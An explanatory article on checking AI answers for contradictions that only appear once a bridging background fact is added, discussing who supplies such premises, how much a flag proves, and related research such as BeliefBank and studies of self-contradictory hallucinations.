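# Who supplies the background facts when AI answers are checked for contradictions

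## Why some contradictions need an extra fact

A consistency check audits an AI system by comparing its answers with one another. If two answers cannot both be true, at least one is false, so the person running the check can detect an error without knowing which answer is wrong. This makes the method attractive when nobody has an answer key. But many conflicts are not apparent from the answers alone.

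Suppose a clinic asks a medical model about a patient with kidney disease. In one conversation the model answers, "This patient can safely take ibuprofen." In another it answers, "This patient must avoid all NSAIDs." NSAIDs (nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs) are a family of common painkillers. The situation is ordinary. *Knowledge and awareness of nonpharmacist salespersons regarding over-the-counter drug use*, a study from Japan, reports that the package inserts of over-the-counter NSAIDs warn against their use in patients with kidney disease.

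The two answers are compatible on their own. A reader who had never heard of ibuprofen could take it for an antihistamine and accept both. They conflict once we add a third statement, that ibuprofen is an NSAID, which anyone can confirm in MedlinePlus' *Ibuprofen*, a US government drug page. If the patient must avoid all NSAIDs and ibuprofen is one, the patient must avoid ibuprofen, which rules out "can safely take". A background fact needed to derive a contradiction is a *bridging premise*, and a contradiction that depends on one is a *bridged contradiction*. The AI system whose answers are being checked is the *audited model*.

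### The definition, and Mozart's birthplace

The formal definition comes from research on textual inference, the study of what follows from a piece of text. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, described contradictions that arise only in the context of a body of background knowledge, K. Write A and B for the two answers, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ⊨ for "logically implies". Alone, the answers are consistent:

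A ⊭ ¬B and B ⊭ ¬A

With K added, they are not:

(K ∧ A) ⊨ ¬B or (K ∧ B) ⊨ ¬A

In classical logic the two halves of the last line stand or fall together, so a checker needs to derive only one of them.

When someone applies the formula to an AI system, K also has to be compatible with each answer separately. If K contradicts A, then K and A together imply anything, including ¬B, so A will "conflict" with every other answer the model gives. For example, if K includes the fact that ibuprofen is an NSAID and a model denies it, a naive check would find that the denial contradicts the model's answer about the capital of France. The actual disagreement is between the model and K, and it should be reported separately.

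*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) classifies a conflict as explicit if detecting it takes at most one inferential step, and as implicit if it takes at least two. The number of steps doesn't determine whether an extra fact is needed. A contradiction in a logic puzzle can take ten steps to find even when the puzzle contains every fact the solver needs, whereas a bridged contradiction depends on a fact that neither answer contains.

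Ritter and colleagues illustrate their definition with sentences about Mozart. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna" conflict, while "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" do not, although the grammar is nearly the same. To detect the conflict, a program needs three bridging premises: that "Mozart" refers to the same man in both sentences, that "was born in" links each person to a single place (a *functional* relation), and that Salzburg and Vienna are incompatible locations. Most human readers would notice at most one of these. The ibuprofen pair also has unstated premises, since both answers must concern the same patient in the same state of health.

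Suppose one page says Mozart was born in Salzburg and another says he was born in Austria. A program that knows people have only one birthplace, but treats every place name as a separate place, will report a conflict. It needs the extra fact that Salzburg is in Austria to recognise that both statements can be true. False alarms like this vastly outnumbered real conflicts when Ritter and colleagues searched web text. Some came from synonyms, such as "renal failure" and "kidney failure" for the cause of Mozart's death. Others came from different people with the same name, such as one John Smith born in 1997 and another born in 1883.

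Background facts can reveal a conflict or clear one up, but they do so in different ways. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a contradiction: if K and A imply ¬B, then K, A and any further fact also imply ¬B. "Salzburg is in Austria" clears up a conflict by correcting the program's unstated assumption that Salzburg and Austria are separate places. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives a similar example, in which Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. The two statements look incompatible if we assume that people buy coffee for themselves, but Cassie's chore is to fetch it for her coworkers. A checker with too few facts will therefore miss some conflicts and report others that don't exist.

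### Strict and loose contradiction

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) describes two standards for deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. The strict standard requires that there be no possible world in which both are true. The loose standard, which the paper adopts, requires only that they be "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are not contradictory under the strict standard, because each could have sold the other a boat. Most readers see a contradiction anyway, and the pair counts as one under the loose standard.

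The loose standard suits anyone looking for discrepancies between reports. Its drawback for a bridged check is that it lets the reader add background knowledge without writing it down. Anyone who calls the boat sentences contradictory has assumed that they describe a single sale. The strict standard, applied to A, B and a written K, requires the reader to state that assumption, so that others can dispute it.

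The instructions that De Marneffe (2012) wrote for human annotators, reproduced in *What's That Supposed to Mean?*, show how much background annotators supply without stating it. They were to imagine that two documents came from about the same time and ask whether it was very unlikely that both passages could be true. Unless something suggested otherwise, they were to assume that "a woman" in one passage and "a woman" in the other were the same woman. They were also to use their sense of how often such events happen to decide whether two reports described one event, and they had to be able to state a clear basis for each contradiction. In her example, one text has a group travelling west to Mosul and another has the group coming from Syria, "which is to the east of Mosul". Syria is actually west of Mosul, so even a careful expert got a simple background fact wrong. With the premise as printed,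 the two reports agree, because travellers from the east would be heading west. They conflict only when the geography is corrected.

The evidence is mixed on whether people agree with one another under the loose standard. De Marneffe compared her labels on one test set with those of assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who had the same instructions, and found agreement of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chan and colleagues studied 275 sentence pairs for which "contradiction" was the most frequent label among 100 annotators. The annotators were not unanimous on any pair, and on average 62% of them chose that label. Chan and colleagues picked these pairs because the contradictions were contentious, so the 62% figure doesn't apply to sentence pairs in general, but it does show that a "contradiction" label can rest on a modest majority.

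### What kinds of facts are missing

De Marneffe and colleagues sorted contradictions by cause. Those that depend on world knowledge made up 27.5% of the contradictions in a development set from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) competitions, in which programs judge whether one text follows from another. They made up 13.0% of a collection of 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources. One example pairs the statement that Microsoft Israel, among the company's first foreign branches, opened in 1989 with the statement that Microsoft itself was established in 1989. Seeing the conflict requires knowing that a company normally exists before its foreign branches do. The 13.0% figure may well understate how common such cases are, because people assembled the collection by looking for contradictions, and those that depend on world knowledge are the easiest to overlook.

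LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, give a finer breakdown. They took 108 text pairs from the fifth RTE competition that linguistic knowledge alone could not settle, wrote out the reasoning for each, and arrived at 221 statements of world knowledge. Five students then sorted the statements into 20 categories. These are the six largest:

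| Kind of knowledge | Share of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 16.5% | Canberra is the capital of Australia |
| Functional relations | 8.7% | A person has only one father |
| Definitions | 7.8% | A "seat" holds one person |
| Preconditions | 7.1% | A naturalized citizen of a place was not born there |
| Support and opposition | 6.6% | Whoever founds an organization supports it |
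| Arithmetic | 6.1% | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people |

The survey gives only a rough picture of bridging premises. It mixes cases where one text follows from the other with cases where the two conflict. It also leaves out pairs that depend mainly on a fact that one thing is a kind of another, such as "ibuprofen is an NSAID", because databases of such facts already existed.

LoBue and Yates remark that their example rules hold usually or typically, not universally. This matters for an audit, as the rule about naturalized citizens shows. The rule works fairly well in countries that grant citizenship by birthplace. In Switzerland, however, a child born to foreign parents does not become Swiss at birth and may naturalize later, so a model that called someone "born in Zurich" and "a naturalized Swiss citizen" would have made no mistake. Such a rule is a *contested premise*, meaning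 one that informed people reject or accept only with qualifications.

### The check in five steps

A capable language model asked whether two answers conflict may fail to supply the missing fact. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) tested 16 recent models on dialogues in which a user's new request implicitly conflicts with an earlier one, such as adding a late-night jazz show to a trip for "my wife and kids". Asked to classify each dialogue, the models caught 25% of these conflicts on average, and the best model caught 53%. Because the conflicts were between a user's requests, the percentages do not carry over to contradictions between a model's answers, but the pattern of errors probably does. In the models that Wang and colleagues examined closely, mistakes clustered where the model had failed to identify the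 reason for the conflict, and it then tended to classify the dialogue as normal.

A bridged check therefore makes the reason a separate item. It runs as follows.

1. Pair the answers. With *n* answers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 200 answers already give 19,900, and some selection by topic is usually necessary. The two ibuprofen answers belong together because they concern one patient's medication.
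2. Propose a premise that might connect them: "Ibuprofen is an NSAID."
3. Accept or reject the premise. Someone, or something, has to vouch for it.
4. Draw the inference. From "must avoid all NSAIDs" and the accepted premise it follows that the patient must avoid ibuprofen, which is incompatible with "can safely take ibuprofen".
5. Flag the pair. A *flag* is the report that the two answers contradict each other, and the *checker* is the person, program or second model that draws the inference and issues it.

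Whoever accepts a premise has to judge whether it fits the wording of the answers, as well as whether it is true. Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, discusses a news item saying that the price cap on text messages sent from abroad will fall to 11 euro cents, "from about 29 cents on average today". Clark treats this and the claim that such a text cost 46 cents as a provable contradiction, given the rules that a price cap limits the price and that whatever falls from a level was at that level before. Both rules are reasonable, but the 29 cents is an average, so some messages could have cost 46.

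A premise enters the check on the authority of its *supplier*, which can be one of three parties. The first is the *overseer*, the person or team responsible for judging the audited model. A pharmacist on that team, for example, would accept the ibuprofen premise from her own knowledge. The second is an external source, such as a drug database. The third is the audited model itself, if the overseer asks it "Is ibuprofen an NSAID?" and uses its reply.

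The supplier of a premise is whoever accepts it, even if someone else proposed it. If a second language model generates a thousand candidates and the pharmacist accepts sixty, she is the supplier of those sixty. If she drafts a premise herself but uses it only if the audited model classifies it as true, the audited model is the supplier. The distinction matters because what a flag establishes depends on who accepted the premise.

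### Flag rate and violation rate

The *flag rate* is the share of checked pairs that the checker flags, whether or not the flags are correct. If the checker examines 500 pairs and flags 20, the flag rate is 4%. If the overseer then adds a list of drug facts to the background facts K and the checker flags 35 of the same 500 pairs, the rate rises to 7%. It stays at 7% even if a later reading shows that 12 of the 35 flags were mistaken.

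The *violation rate* is based on rules instead of pairs. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2021) used rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and asked a model about both the condition and the conclusion. Among the rules whose condition the model accepts, the violation rate is the fraction whose conclusion it rejects. If the model accepts the condition of 50 out of 200 rules and rejects the conclusion of 10 of those 50, the violation rate is 10/50, or 20%. The ibuprofen case fits this form once the bridging premise is part of the rule, as in "if a patient must avoid all NSAIDs, then that patient must avoid ibuprofen."

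Dividing the same 10 violations by all 200 rules would give 5%. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) introduced the measure in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* and reported both versions, which can differ widely. They tested a BERT model, a small language model of that period, on the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. The model broke the rule in 18.6% of all sentence pairs, but in 60.3% of the pairs where it had found a contradiction in at least one direction. In roughly seven pairs out of ten, it had found no contradiction in either direction, so the rule did not apply.

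In an audit, the choice of denominator matters most when the model is evasive. If a medical model rarely commits to "must avoid all NSAIDs", the rule has few chances to fail, and violations will look rare as a share of all rules. The violation rate avoids this problem by dividing only by the number of cases where the model accepts the rule's condition. However, there may be very few such cases. If the model accepts only five conditions out of 200, a single broken rule moves the rate by 20 percentage points.

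## What a flag proves under each supplier

Flags counted in the same flag rate can establish different things. If the checker has reasoned correctly, a flag shows that the answers A and B and the bridging premises K₁ to Kₘ cannot all be true. In the ibuprofen case, either the premise that ibuprofen is an NSAID or at least one of the two answers is false. The flag does not show which is false, so an overseer needs some reason to trust the premise before concluding that the model gave a wrong answer.

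### How likely it is that an answer is wrong

If all the premises are true, A and B cannot both be true. The probability that at least one answer is false is therefore no lower than the probability that every premise is true:

P(A or B is false) ≥ P(K₁ to Kₘ are all true)

Call the probability that a premise is false its *uncertainty*, u(K). The chance that at least one premise is false never exceeds the sum of the separate uncertainties, because the sum counts every such case at least once, and counts it twice when two premises fail together. Subtracting from 1 gives

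P(A or B is false) ≥ 1 − (u(K₁) + … + u(Kₘ))

If an answer contradicts a premise that has a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that the answer is wrong is at least 0.99. If it contradicts three premises taken together, each with a 0.9 probability of being true, the uncertainties add up to 0.3, so the probability that the answer is wrong is only guaranteed to be at least 0.7.

This applies a general theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it in 1966 and presents it as the first main result of the philosopher Ernest Adams's probability logic. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) illustrates why the theorem holds with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, laid lengthwise in a matchbox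 1 unit long. Their lengths total 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of premises grows. The last column below shows the probability that all the premises are true if their errors are independent.

| Premises | Probability of each | Guaranteed minimum | If errors are independent |
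|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.349 |

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, do not assume that the premises are independent, because that is a further claim about the world that logic does not supply. They also show that if an argument needs every one of its premises, some assignment of probabilities gives the conclusion exactly its minimum probability. This happens when the errors never coincide. By contrast, if three premises at 0.9 always fail together, the probability that all are true is 0.9.

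Errors do more damage across an audit when many flags depend on the same one. Forty flags may come from one faulty database entry, and correcting it removes the support for all forty.

Claims about many flags at once need similar care. If 100 flags each rest on a separate premise with probability 0.99, then on average at least 99 of them expose a wrong answer. But the uncertainties of the 100 premises add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum probability that all 100 flags do so is zero. Adams and Levine make the same point with a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. Even if each report is very probably right, it is unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats. Concluding that at least 600 are seems reasonable, because a few wrong reports would not make that false.

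### The premise's probability after the flag

The 0.99 in these calculations has to be the probability that the premise is true, given that the overseer knows about the flag. The source's general accuracy can be a poor substitute, because premises involved in flags are false more often than premises in the source as a whole.

In an invented example, a source offers 10,000 premises and is 99% accurate, so 100 are false. The audited model makes few errors, so only 99 of the 9,900 true premises reveal a conflict. False premises are more likely to conflict with correct answers, and 33 of the 100 produce a flag. That makes 132 flags, a quarter of which rest on a false premise. For a randomly chosen flag, the guarantee is 0.75, although the source is right 99% of the time. That guarantee falls as the model improves. If the model's answers contained no errors, every correctly derived flag would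 rest on a false premise. An overseer should therefore re-examine the premises behind flags, even when the source has a good record.

The guarantee also doesn't identify which answer is wrong. If the probability that A or B is false is at least 0.99, their separate probabilities of error add up to at least 0.99, so at least one of them is 0.495 or higher. A clinician who chose between the two ibuprofen answers by tossing a coin would have at least a 49.5% chance of picking a false one. Both answers may also be wrong. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had language models write encyclopedia-style text and alternative versions of individual sentences, then looked for contradictions between the two versions. In 63.1% of the contradictions that ChatGPT produced, both sentences were false. Most of those contradictions were probably visible without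 a bridging premise, but both answers can also be false when one is needed, so deleting one answer doesn't ensure that the other is true.

### One flag, three readings

Suppose the checker flags the ibuprofen pair three times, each time with the same premise from a different supplier. The derivation is identical each time, but what the overseer is entitled to conclude from it depends on who supplied the premise.

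If the pharmacist supplied the premise herself, the flag shows that the two answers together conflict with her belief that ibuprofen is an NSAID, so she cannot keep that belief and rely on both answers. This holds even if she is mistaken about ibuprofen, in which case she should revise her belief. To conclude that the model erred, she also needs her premise to be true. That is hardly in doubt for ibuprofen, but another competent overseer might reject a contested premise, such as the rule that naturalized citizens of a country were not born there, and therefore reject the flag.

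When the premise comes from a drug database, a flag shows that the two answers cannot both be true if the database is right. If the database later turns out to be wrong, that conditional still holds but gives no reason to doubt the answers. Unlike with the pharmacist's premise, other people can look up the entry and dispute it without knowing what she believes. Reference sources contain errors and internal contradictions, as researchers have measured in Wikipedia, so an entry settles the matter only as far as its source can be trusted.

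When the audited model supplies the premise itself, a flag proves more in one respect. The model has asserted all three statements, and they cannot all be true, so at least one must be false. This conclusion doesn't depend on trusting a pharmacist or a database. Mündler and colleagues similarly argue that when two sentences conflict, at least one must be wrong, and that no outside knowledge is needed to establish this. Adding a bridging premise extends their argument from two statements to three or more.

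When the model supplies the background fact, the error may lie in that fact. Suppose the model answers "This patient can safely take paracetamol" and "This patient must avoid all NSAIDs", then tells the overseer, when asked, that paracetamol is an NSAID, which is false. The flag is correct because the model has made a false statement, but both pieces of medical advice may be sound. An overseer who treated the flag as proof that the advice was wrong could withdraw a painkiller that the patient can take.

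In the notation above, the probability that at least one of A, B and K is false is 1. The probability that A or B is false is still only guaranteed to be at least 1 − u(K), and u(K) is now the model's own chance of stating a false premise. Models do state false premises, and an audit is partly meant to find out how often this one does. Inferring that one of the model's two answers is wrong because the model accepts the premise is therefore *circular*, since the inference depends on the reliability being tested. Concluding only that at least one of the three statements is false avoids this circularity.

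### What has to hold for any of these readings

All three readings depend on the members of the set being truly incompatible, which requires each term to keep the same meaning throughout. A doctor who tells a heart patient to avoid NSAIDs may intend an exception for the low-dose aspirin the patient already takes, although pharmacologists class aspirin as an NSAID. Combining her instruction with that textbook premise produces an apparent contradiction, even though what she meant is consistent with the textbook. A premise from the audited model needs the same scrutiny, since the model may use "NSAID" broadly when classifying drugs and narrowly when giving advice.

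The statements must also concern the same situation. "Can safely take ibuprofen" may have been true in March, before the patient developed kidney disease, and "must avoid all NSAIDs" may have been true in June. Mündler and colleagues control for this when they collect their pairs. To get a second sentence about the researcher William T. Freeman, they give the model the same opening text and ask it to complete "He; was born; _". The fixed part keeps both sentences about his birth, and the blank allows a different answer. In one example, the model first gave his date of birth as August 15, 1955, then filled the blank with 1960. An auditor who compares answers from ordinary conversations has no such control, and may need to add "the patient's condition has not changed" to the set as another premise, which is itself uncertain.

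The inference must also be valid. Edgington contrasts two cases that look alike. If Mary gets a higher mark than John in a test and John gets a higher mark than Sue, Mary must have a higher mark than Sue. But in a round-robin tennis tournament, where everyone plays everyone, Mary can beat John, John can beat Sue, and Sue can beat Mary. A checker that treated "beats" like "gets a higher mark than" would flag a possible set of results as contradictory. Her example also shows that the argument doesn't have to be valid by its grammatical form, as long as the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false.

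Under the loose standard of contradiction, the guarantee needs one more deduction. Let δ be the probability that A, B and all the premises are true after all. Then

P(A or B is false) ≥ 1 − (u(K₁) + … + u(Kₘ)) − δ

With one premise at 0.99 and δ at 0.05, the minimum drops from 0.99 to 0.94. The checker's own mistakes can lower it by more than that. When Mündler and colleagues applied their detector, a prompted language model, to question answering, between 74.2% and 83.8% of the contradictions it reported were real. At that precision, roughly one flag in six to one in four is a false alarm, which is a much larger source of error than a premise with a 1% chance of being false. The models date from 2023, and later ones may do better.

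### The standard the model has to meet

Changing the supplier also changes what the model must do to pass. When the overseer supplies the premises, the model passes if its answers are jointly acceptable to someone who shares her beliefs. When a database supplies them, the answers must agree with the database wherever the checker consults it. When the model supplies its own, its statements only need to be consistent with each other.

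Suppose the model misclassifies ibuprofen as an antihistamine. Its advice to the kidney patient is to avoid all NSAIDs, but it lists ibuprofen as safe and answers "no" when asked whether ibuprofen is an NSAID. The check flags the two pieces of advice as contradictory if the pharmacist or the database supplies the fact that ibuprofen is an NSAID. If the model supplies the background facts, its error keeps that fact out of the check, so the contradiction isn't flagged.

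The error can spread much further without producing a conflict. If the names ibuprofen and paracetamol were swapped in every true statement about them, the new statements would be as consistent as the originals, because consistency depends only on the pattern in which the names occur. A model with these statements as its premises would give the wrong drug class, risks and advice for both medicines, and checking its answers against those premises would never reveal the errors.

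Philosophers have long raised this difficulty for coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two versions. In the isolation objection, it is unclear why the internal fit of a set of beliefs should be a guide to anything outside it. In the alternative systems objection, any coherent system can have an equally coherent rival that is incompatible with it. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to some beliefs that lie close to experience. An audit could similarly fix a few premises by independent means. With an outside premise about either drug's class, it would catch the exchanged names at once.

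There is some evidence that the problem arises in practice. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in meaning if not in wording, across every sample (15 randomly sampled responses plus the model's most likely one). Comparing these answers with each other reveals no contradiction. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply the same concept across related prompts. It reports that in a medical case study, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after the study controlled for benchmark performance. Neither paper tested bridging premises, and an association in one case study doesn't prove that consistency causes mistakes. But the association is a reason not to treat a low flag rate on the model's own premises as a sign of accuracy.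 Training a model to remove its contradictions raises a related problem. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers methods for making answers consistent, but reports no effective way yet to make them consistent with both each other and reality.

The advantage of internal coherence as a standard is that it applies even where there is nothing to look up. Mündler and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions with text from the web. A model that fails a coherence check has certainly made an error somewhere, though passing shows little. Edgington similarly defends consistency as part of a method for rooting out mistakes, since an inconsistency is a sign that we should investigate further. She adds that the virtues of consistency alone "are not that impressive".

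### What happens when the overseer adds premises

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a contradiction, because a new statement can rule out possible situations but cannot restore any. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a checker flags a pair only when it can derive a contradiction, and has time to complete every derivation, giving it more premises can raise the flag rate but cannot lower it.

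Many checkers flag a pair by default and withdraw the flag if they find an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the standard example of a bird named Tweety. Birds usually fly, so a checker might flag "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly". If someone then adds that Tweety is a penguin, the checker should withdraw the flag. Classical logic would allow this only if the original rule had been "birds fly unless they are exceptions", with "Tweety is no exception" as a separate premise that the checker could drop.

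Ritter and colleagues built a program that works in this second way, searching web text for conflicts about birthplaces and similar matters. It starts with pairs of statements that give different values for a functional relation, then uses outside facts to discard the harmless pairs. "Mozart was born in 1756" and "Mozart was born in Salzburg", for example, give different values for "was born in". The program drops this pair because it uses dictionaries of names to identify one value as a date and the other as a place. It uses a gazetteer and WordNet, a database of word relations, to check whether one place lies inside another. Both sources are reliable but incomplete, so some harmless pairs stay flagged because a fact is missing.

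The same premise can create a conflict or remove one. Given that Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, "the patient takes Advil" conflicts with "the patient takes no ibuprofen". But suppose the overseer asks twice which single painkiller the patient takes, and the model replies "Advil" and then "ibuprofen". A checker that flags different names by default will report a conflict unless it has the premise.

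When judging how well a flag is supported, an overseer should add up the uncertainties of only the premises that the derivation uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on logic and probability gives an argument with four premises whose uncertainties add up to 9/11. One premise, with an uncertainty of 4/11, is irrelevant to the conclusion, and leaving it out cuts the total to 5/11. An overseer who loads a thousand drug facts into the check therefore doesn't have to add up a thousand uncertainties for each flag, provided the checker reports which facts it used.

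A second premise that separately leads to the same contradiction can strengthen a flag. Suppose either of two premises alone would make A and B incompatible, and each has a 0.9 probability of being true. The flag lacks support only if both premises are false. The probability of that is at most 0.1, and it falls to 0.01 if their errors are independent. If the premises come from two copies of one database, it stays at 0.1 because the copies share the same errors.

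### Premises that contradict each other

Monotony causes a problem when K contradicts itself. Suppose one part of K states that ibuprofen is an NSAID and another, through a data-entry mistake, states that it is not. A checker that follows classical logic can then reason as follows.

1. K contains "Ibuprofen is an NSAID".
2. It follows that "ibuprofen is an NSAID, or Mozart was not born in Salzburg", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is.
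3. K also contains "Ibuprofen is not an NSAID", which rules out the first half.
4. Therefore Mozart was not born in Salzburg.

The same steps refute any statement, so the checker flags every pair of answers as contradictory. Logicians call this *explosion*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* traces the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century, and notes that large databases commonly contain inconsistent information because operators make mistakes or the data come from several sources. It also points out that no general procedure can detect every logical inconsistency, so cleaning the premises beforehand may not be enough.

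The probability bound does not support these flags. If the premises cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their uncertainties add up to at least 1 and the bound guarantees only a minimum probability of zero. If a supplier assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of two contradictory premises, at least one of those figures is wrong.

A common remedy is to form the *maximal consistent subsets* of K, each containing as many of the premises as possible without a contradiction. In the example, one subset keeps "ibuprofen is an NSAID", the other keeps its denial, and both keep everything else. The checker then flags a pair only if the contradiction follows from every subset. It still flags the two birthplaces of Mozart, because both subsets contain the facts about birthplaces. It no longer flags the ibuprofen pair, because only one subset contains the premise behind that contradiction.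 However, a single bad entry can hide a real conflict until someone corrects the entry.

The meaning of an inconsistent K also depends on who supplied it. If the overseeing team did, two of its pharmacists may have accepted incompatible premises. If K came from a database, the database may need correcting. Neither problem is evidence about the audited model. If the model supplied the premises, however, their inconsistency is a result of the audit, because the checker knows that at least one of the model's statements is false without looking at A or B.

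## Premises supplied by the human overseer

An overseer can supply bridging premises in two ways. She can read a pair of answers and write down whatever fact would make them conflict, or she can write general rules in advance and have a program apply them. Reading each pair suits a small job, such as a pharmacist checking forty worrying pairs. General rules suit an audit of thousands of answers, but the overseer has to commit to them before she has seen the cases they will apply to.

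### Case by case

Research on entailment, which asks whether one text follows from another, offers a close test of having people supply the premises. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, randomly picked 150 problems that the organisers of the third RTE competition had labelled as valid inferences. Three experts in logic or linguistics judged each problem again, and each expert judged 30 problems. They were told to be especially wary of missing premises. An expert who accepted an inference could name any unstated premise it relied on, and one who rejected it could give a reason.

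| Expert's judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with nothing missing | 223 | 49.7% |
| Yes, given a missing premise | 146 | 32.5% |
| No, with a reason | 47 | 10.5% |
| No, without a reason | 33 | 7.3% |

The total is 449 because one expert left a problem unanswered. In half of the judgements, the experts expressed some doubt about inferences that the competition had treated as settled.

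Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis then reviewed the responses and classified the problems themselves. They accepted 44 as they stood, accepted 64 with added premises, and rejected 42. They were stricter than the average expert because, on many problems, they sided with a minority who had noticed the gap. If that minority was right, experts often miss premises. Even if all 226 doubtful judgements were about the 106 problems that the two did not accept as they stood, experts expressed no doubt in at least 28% of their judgements on those problems. Some of those experts may have seen the gap but not written it down, since naming a premise was optional.

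The study concerns entailment, and nobody in it checked a model's answers for contradictions. But a text entails a claim exactly when it contradicts the claim's denial, so a premise needed to infer a claim can also be needed to establish a contradiction. In one problem, the parents of Carl Smith, a skater in a coma, consent on 8 August to turning off his life support, and the claim is that he died that day. The inference needs the premises that somebody turned off the machine that day and that turning off life support always results in death. If a model gave this account in one answer and said in another that Smith was alive on 9 August, the two answers would contradict each other only if both premises held. The second premise is false, since Karen Ann Quinlan, an American woman who never regained consciousness, lived for nine years after doctors took her off a ventilator in 1976.

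The percentages do not apply to an audit, because someone had already judged each of the 150 inferences valid, whereas two answers taken at random from a model are usually unrelated.

### The Philip Morris case

Experts can agree that a premise is missing and still disagree about whether to add it. Three experts judged whether a text describing Philip Morris as the group "that makes Marlboro" supports the claim that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. Two said yes, on condition that making a product implies owning the brand, and the third said no because it doesn't imply that.

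That difference would decide whether a consistency check flags a pair of answers. Suppose a model answers "Philip Morris makes Marlboro" and "Philip Morris does not own the Marlboro brand". The first two experts would flag the pair if they accepted their own condition, and the third would not. The third is right about the general rule, since companies often make goods under licence for a brand's owner. The other two could use the narrower premise that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. But that premise contradicts the second answer regardless of the first, so using it would correct the model rather than reveal a contradiction between its answers.

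Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis noticed the same difficulty with a text about the atomic bomb that "was exploded on Hiroshima". One expert objected that this does not entail that anyone dropped a bomb, since bombs can explode without being dropped. Most readers already know that an aircraft dropped it, so they believe the conclusion without relying on the text. A well-informed overseer constantly risks doing the same. If the pharmacist adds "this patient cannot take ibuprofen" to the background facts, she has settled the case herself, and any disagreement is between her and the model.

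The 42 rejected problems also show which premises people accept without noticing. In 12 of them, the original label depended on treating a claim as a fact. For example, the British Medical Association had warned that mental health problems in the young were rising, and the competition counted this as showing that they were. In another 8, the label depended on treating an intention or a permission as a completed action, as when a footballer whose club "allowed" him to leave was counted as having left. In 6, it depended on assuming that something true in the past was still true. An overseer who makes these mistakes will flag contradictions that don't exist. For example, they might flag a model for reporting the Association's warning in one answer and expressing doubt in another that the problems are rising, although the two answers are consistent.

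This kind of care takes a lot of time. Collecting the judgements took nearly six months, although the experts came from the authors' own contacts and each author took a set of 30 problems. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis estimate that each problem takes several minutes of scarce expert work. At three minutes a pair, the 19,900 pairs that 200 answers produce would take one reader almost 1,000 hours, and a panel of three almost 3,000 hours in total. Selecting pairs by topic would greatly reduce this, but someone would still have to find the relevant sentences. Clark remarks that most of the text in many of the competition's problems is irrelevant, and that deciding which parts are relevant is hard for a computer.

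### Rules written in advance

Once a person approves a general rule, it can be used to check many answers. The dataset behind BeliefBank contains 2,612 rules, of which 1,836 are implications, such as the rule that dogs have tails. The other 776 are exclusions, such as "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish". Kassner and colleagues took the implications from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and removed the factually wrong ones by hand. People therefore count as the supplier of the implications, because they decided which ones to keep.

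The exclusion rules are less well justified. Kassner and colleagues assumed that two entries listed side by side under the same heading in a taxonomy exclude each other, and described this as an approximation. The assumption works for birds and fish, but a taxonomy that listed "doctor" and "parent" under "person" would yield the rule that no doctor is a parent. Because people vouched for the method and not for each rule, the rules come largely from the taxonomy.

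The rules contain a variable, so the same ones could apply to 85 animals and plants. The test model was Macaw, a question-answering system of the time. Its violation rate was about 27.5% by the end of the questions. Most of its errors came from answering yes to false statements. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false ones it accepted included the statement that a poodle is a bathroom.

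Kassner and colleagues then used the rules to repair the model's answers. A program changed answers to reduce the number of broken rules, with a penalty for overriding answers the model had given confidently. The violation rate fell to 4%, and F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that combines the two percentages above, rose from 69.3 to 85.8.

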